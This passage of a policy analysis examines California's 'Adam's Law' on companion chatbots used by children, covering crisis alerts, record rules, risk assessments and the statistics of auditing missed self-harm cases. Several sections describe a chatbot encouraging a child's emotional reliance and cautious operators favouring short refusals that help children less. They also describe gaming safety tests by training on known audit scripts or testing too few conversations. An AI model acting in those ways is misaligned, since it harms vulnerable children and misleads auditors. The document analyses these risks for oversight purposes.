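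The exception for dangerous alerts depends on information that a self-harm classifier isn't designed to detect. A teenager whose message triggers the classifier may have written an hour earlier that their father hits them. The operator would need a second check for signs that home is unsafe, and finding none would be only weak evidence that home is safe. The chatbot could ask which adult the teenager would feel safe with. The law doesn't specify whether the operator must tell the child before or after it alerts the parent, but telling the child first gives them a chance to explain why the alert would be dangerous. If it is unclear whether the alert would be dangerous, the operator can use the helpline option.

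Operators must also warn children with linked accounts that a parent may be told about "potential risks to the child's safety or well-being". That covers much more than imminent threats. A teenager might reasonably conclude that any sad remark could reach their parents, and write less to the chatbot as a result.

### Records after an alert

After a parental alert, the operator must preserve any record of a chatbot conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm. It must keep the record for at least three years in a usable, exportable form, and it can't delete the child's account during that time. Parents can still request the child's data under California's privacy act.

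The helpline option doesn't trigger this duty. An operator worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer the 988 button, although ordinary court rules on preserving evidence may still apply. Requiring the same records after either response would have removed that incentive.

The duty also applies if the operator knows that a child "has died or engaged in serious self-harm based on the child user's conversations". This could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to it. Under either reading, the operator must alert a parent if practicable, unless it has already done so.

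That later alert has no exception for a child it might endanger. An operator could argue that a dangerous alert isn't "practicable", but the word usually refers to whether something can be done, and the legislature wrote an express exception for the earlier alert. A teenager with an abusive parent is therefore less protected after surviving an attempt than before it.

### Support without treatment or reliance

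Adam's Law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from attempting to diagnose or treat a child's mental health, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. They must also take reasonable measures to prevent replies that encourage a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, claim a special understanding of the child, or discourage the child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern.

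A chatbot that supports a suicidal teenager comes close to several of these limits. Crisis counsellors ask directly about suicide and help the person make a safety plan, which could look like treatment. The law is better read as allowing a chatbot to do both, because crisis line volunteers do so without being clinicians and the law itself requires "timely in-service support". It also lets chatbots give children information about "unsafe circumstances", which should include being suicidal.

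Here is how the law would probably apply to some possible replies:

| Reply to a suicidal sixteen-year-old | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" | Allowed, because it asks about safety and doesn't name a condition |
| "You have major depression." | Barred as a diagnosis |
| "Who could be with you tonight?" | Allowed, though the question is also part of a clinical safety plan |
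| "I understand you better than your family does." | Barred as a claim of special understanding |
| "I can stay in this chat while you call 988." | Allowed |

In the refusal test by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 wrote, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." That reply would be harder to judge in a service that admits children, because it offers comfort but could encourage a lonely teenager to rely on the chatbot. A developer would need training examples that reward both staying in the conversation and helping the child reach someone else, because the model would learn to be cold if reviewers simply marked down warmth.

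A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the ban on attempting to "diagnose or treat" doesn't distinguish harmful conduct from ordinary, good-faith interactions, but the legislature kept the phrase. Operators worried about violating the ban may prefer a short refusal with a helpline number, which avoids that risk but helps the child less.

SB 903, a separate bill, could add to that caution by banning companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots and requiring licensed professionals to review some uses of AI for triage or screening. Tobey and colleagues reported in mid-September that the governor had not yet acted on the bill.

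The time limits could also end a chat during a crisis. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. The text makes no exception for a child who discloses suicidal thoughts shortly before the limit. An explicit exception would have been better, but an operator could argue that the crisis protocol takes priority, or could keep the helpline connection open after the chat stops.

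The rule on memory has a clearer safety exception. Operators must turn off memory of earlier conversations by default, but they can use information necessary to keep the child safe. For sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds, they can turn memory on by default if they have effective controls, such as limits on long exchanges, to keep their safeguards from weakening. OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, defends memory as a way to recognise "concerning patterns". That is a good reason to keep a safety record, but a much weaker reason to remember everything else a teenager says.

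### When an update needs a new assessment

Before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them. The assessment must summarise the operator's test results for each covered harm and cite the public benchmarks and research consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. The assessment must also document measures that reasonably mitigate the risks found.

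The enacted text ties these assessments to releases, although GovBuddy's summary describes them as annual. Earlier drafts printed in CalMatters (2026) show that legislators removed a requirement to complete an assessment by July 1, 2027. A chatbot released before that date apparently needs no assessment until its first substantial modification. Legislators also dropped the requirement to consider data from actual use, so an operator could assess a chatbot using only simulated teenagers.

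A substantial modification is a new version, release or other update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". The definition doesn't mention fine-tuning, so whether fine-tuning counts depends on how much it changes the chatbot. OpenAI's October 2025 update would almost certainly have qualified, because it more than halved failures in hard self-harm conversations. A fine-tuning run that only improved how the chatbot formats lists probably wouldn't qualify.

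An operator can also make a substantial modification without training the model. On claude.ai, the system prompt raised Fable 5.1's pass rate in simulated self-harm conversations from 60% to 94%. A service that admitted children would struggle to argue that adding a prompt with that much effect was not a substantial modification. Changing a classifier's threshold could matter just as much, if the classifier counts as part of the chatbot.

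An operator has to test a chatbot to find out whether its performance has changed materially, and a small test can miss a large change. With 50 conversations per version and a pass rate around 94%, an ordinary statistical test could distinguish two versions only if they differed by at least about nine percentage points. With 1,000 conversations and a pass rate around 91%, it could detect a difference of about 2.5 points. An operator that wanted to avoid assessments could test too few conversations and report that it found no material change.

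Small updates can also add up. If five updates in a row each lower the pass rate by one point, none looks material on its own, but together they lower it by five points. The law doesn't address this. The sensible practice is to compare each update with the last version the operator formally assessed, not with the previous release.

If an operator rents its model, an update by the supplier may substantially change the companion app even if the operator changes nothing. The operator still makes the chatbot available, so it should use a fixed model version and test the replacement before switching.

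Adam's Law has no emergency exception, so an operator that discovers a dangerous failure must still assess a substantial fix before releasing it. But the law sets no minimum length for the assessment and requires an extra audit only if the assessment shows an increased risk to children. An operator with its tests ready shouldn't lose much time.

### Training on children's conversations

The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, asked the legislature to ban training on children's conversations. The enacted law instead bars operators from selling children's personal information and lets them use it only where necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect users' safety and security, or comply with the law.

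Using flagged conversations to improve a self-harm classifier would probably qualify as protecting safety if the operator needed them, but using them to make the chatbot more engaging wouldn't. General fine-tuning is less clear, because an operator might call it "maintaining" the service. That argument is weak if conversations with adults or synthetic conversations would suffice, since the law allows only what is necessary.

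A complete ban would have protected teenagers' privacy better, but it could have made classifiers worse at recognising how teenagers talk about suicide. The purpose limit is a reasonable compromise if someone checks how operators apply it. An auditor could ask for a list of the datasets that include children's messages and the reason for using each.

### Who audits, and who sees the report

Large operators must have an independent auditor complete a child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before first making a companion chatbot public, whichever is later. After that, they must have another audit every two years, and also before releasing any substantial modification for which their risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

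OpenAI's August 2026 update shows how much could depend on that last condition. GPT-5.6 Sol did clearly worse than its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations, but not in OpenAI's experiments with real users. If an operator got these results after its first audit, the simulated result would be strong grounds for requiring another audit before release, but the operator could cite the experiments to argue that the overall risk hadn't risen.

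Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from audits. Small companion apps, some of which may have few safety staff, can therefore operate for years without an audit. Exempt operators still have to assess new releases and maintain a crisis protocol.

The law contains two versions of the audit section, and some summaries describe the wrong one. The first version requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, but it applies only if another bill, AB 1405, does not become law and take effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom signed AB 1405, so the second version, which has no perjury clause, should apply.

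Under the replacement rules described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state from January 1, 2029. A registered auditor can't audit its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its independence. It must give the operator a report that covers the results, the audit's limitations and any important gaps in evidence, with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead.

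Large existing operators must finish their first audits by the day registration becomes compulsory for auditors, so they will probably hire auditors in 2028, before auditors have to register. AB 1405's detailed independence rules apply to registered auditors, and the version of Adam's Law that contained its own independence rules won't apply. Unless the state opens its registry early, the first audits may have to meet little more than the requirement that an "independent third-party auditor" conduct them.

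The auditor reports whether the operator has set up and followed policies to comply with the law, and documents the tests of its safeguards. The text doesn't require the auditor to run new tests or estimate how many children the detector missed. It guarantees the auditor access to "documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, which might not include the chatbot itself or a sample of conversations.

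| Who | What they see |
|---|---|
| Operator | The full report |
| Attorney general | A summary within 30 business days, and the report on request "for cause", with some redactions |
| Public | A high-level summary on the operator's website within 90 days |

An officer of the operator must attest that the summary for the attorney general is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The summary doesn't have to include the auditor's statement of limitations, so an auditor could tell the operator that it had no access to unflagged conversations, and the attorney general might never learn this without requesting the report. The June draft would have let qualified researchers use anonymised audit data and required the attorney general to publish an annual report, but both provisions were removed before the final vote.

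### Finding the cases a detector missed

The hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity missed 150 true cases among 988,665 unflagged users. If an auditor took a random sample of 10,000 of those users, it would contain, on average:

10,000 × 150 ÷ 988,665 ≈ 1.5 missed cases

The sample has about a 22% chance of containing no missed cases, in which case the auditor might wrongly conclude that the detector was almost perfect. If the sample contained one, the auditor would estimate 99 missed cases overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 550. Since the detector caught 1,350 cases, its sensitivity could be anywhere from 71% to nearly 100%.

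Readers' mistakes make this worse. If a reader wrongly marked 1% of non-suicidal users as suicidal, the sample would contain about 100 false cases and one or two real ones, so a second clinician would have to check every apparent miss.

Targeted sampling uses the same reading time better. The auditor divides unflagged users by their classifier scores and reads more from the group just below the threshold, where missed cases are likely to be more common. Suppose the 150 cases fall like this:

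| Classifier score | Unflagged users | Missed cases | Users sampled | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 105 | 6,000 | 31.5 |
| Middling | 100,000 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.9 |
| Low | 868,665 | 15 | 1,000 | 0.02 |

The auditor would now find about 32 cases instead of 1.5, but must weight each case by the number of users it represents to avoid overstating the total. A case in the top group represents about 3.3 users, because the auditor read 6,000 of that group's 20,000, while a case in the bottom group represents about 869.

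Even with this method, if the auditor found no missed cases among the 1,000 low-scoring users sampled, there could still be as many as 2,600 in the whole low-scoring group. This is a realistic concern because the photograph that Adam Raine uploaded on his last night allegedly scored 0% for self-harm, so sampling near the threshold would have missed it.

An auditor can look for blind spots with a second detector that works differently, such as a language model that reads whole conversations. Other leads include complaints from parents and conversations in which the chatbot offered 988 although the classifier hadn't flagged anything. If clinicians confirm the cases that each detector finds, the overlap gives an estimate of the total:

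total cases ≈ (cases found by the first × cases found by the second) ÷ cases found by both

If the first detector found 1,350 people and the second found 1,200, with 1,080 found by both, the estimate would be 1,500. The formula assumes that the detectors' misses are unrelated. If neither detector recognizes certain slang, the people who use it won't appear in either count, and the estimate will be too low.

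Scripted tests avoid the rarity problem because the auditor knows which conversations should trigger a response. The auditor could use test accounts for fictional teenagers to run 500 conversations that express suicidal thoughts directly, through euphemism, in different languages and after hours of unrelated chat. If the detector caught 450, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, give or take about 2.6 points. The auditor should also include conversations about exam stress, fiction and grief to see which ones trigger an unnecessary alert or refusal.

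These tests can cover the whole product, including whether an alert reaches a test parent's account. But a script can't fully reproduce how a real teenager behaves, and an operator could train its model on scripts it has seen. Auditors should therefore keep some scripts secret and write new ones for each audit. They also need a way to test the 988 button without occupying a real counsellor.

Neither method is much use unless the auditor knows which system produced each result. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May, June and August 2026, so an audit every two years could cover a dozen or more versions. The operator should log every change to the model, system prompt, classifier and threshold, with its date and test results. The auditor could then check whether any update the operator called minor had substantially changed the chatbot.

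Sampling real conversations intrudes on users' privacy. Nearly all of the 10,000 people in the sample would have shown no sign of suicidal planning or intent, and some would be children discussing their families, health or sexuality. Adam's Law lets operators require on-site review and restrict auditors' notes. Limits suited to moderators, such as hiding users' names, would also help protect privacy during audits.

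AB 1405 requires registered auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. To limit what they hold, auditors could keep their labels and calculations and leave the transcripts with the operator, provided that another auditor could still verify the work. They would also need a way to report a child who appears to be in danger now, because just recording a missed case from the night before would not be enough.

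### What each side asked for

OpenAI supported the audits and pre-release assessments. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*, it also backed the bill on auditors. Forlini writes that a year earlier the company had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and cost too much to follow. It had also promoted a ballot measure with the advocacy group Common Sense Media. Children Now, another advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes", and the two sponsors dropped it in favour of legislation.

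Other industry groups were less enthusiastic. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the coalition called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed it unless legislators amended it. It considered audits burdensome and ineffective, and said European rules had led to continuous auditing. TechNet warned that operators might need two crisis protocols for the same situation, one under SB 243 and one under the new law. This objection is mostly about drafting, since a single protocol can satisfy both laws if it follows the stricter rule on each point.

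| Group | What it wanted | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovators Network, for startups | Lower assessment and audit costs | Delays audits for smaller companies, but not assessments |
| CFT, an educators' union | A clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate emotional intimacy, affection or friendship with children | Bars simulated romance and claims of emotion, but not friendship |
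| Oakland Privacy | The same protections for adults, and audits every two years | Adopts the two-year cycle, but mainly protects children |

Oakland Privacy's proposal to cover adults would have given them, as well as children, a stronger crisis protocol. It might also have reduced the need to find out who is a child. Operators can already avoid checking ages by giving everyone the children's protections, but few are likely to, because adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the operator knew their age.

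Families lost some of their power to sue shortly before the final vote, according to Gizmodo. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for them, can sue over a failure to follow the crisis protocol or the rules on what chatbots tell children. Adam's Law gives them no right to sue an operator for skipping its risk assessment or audit. Only public prosecutors can enforce those duties, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.
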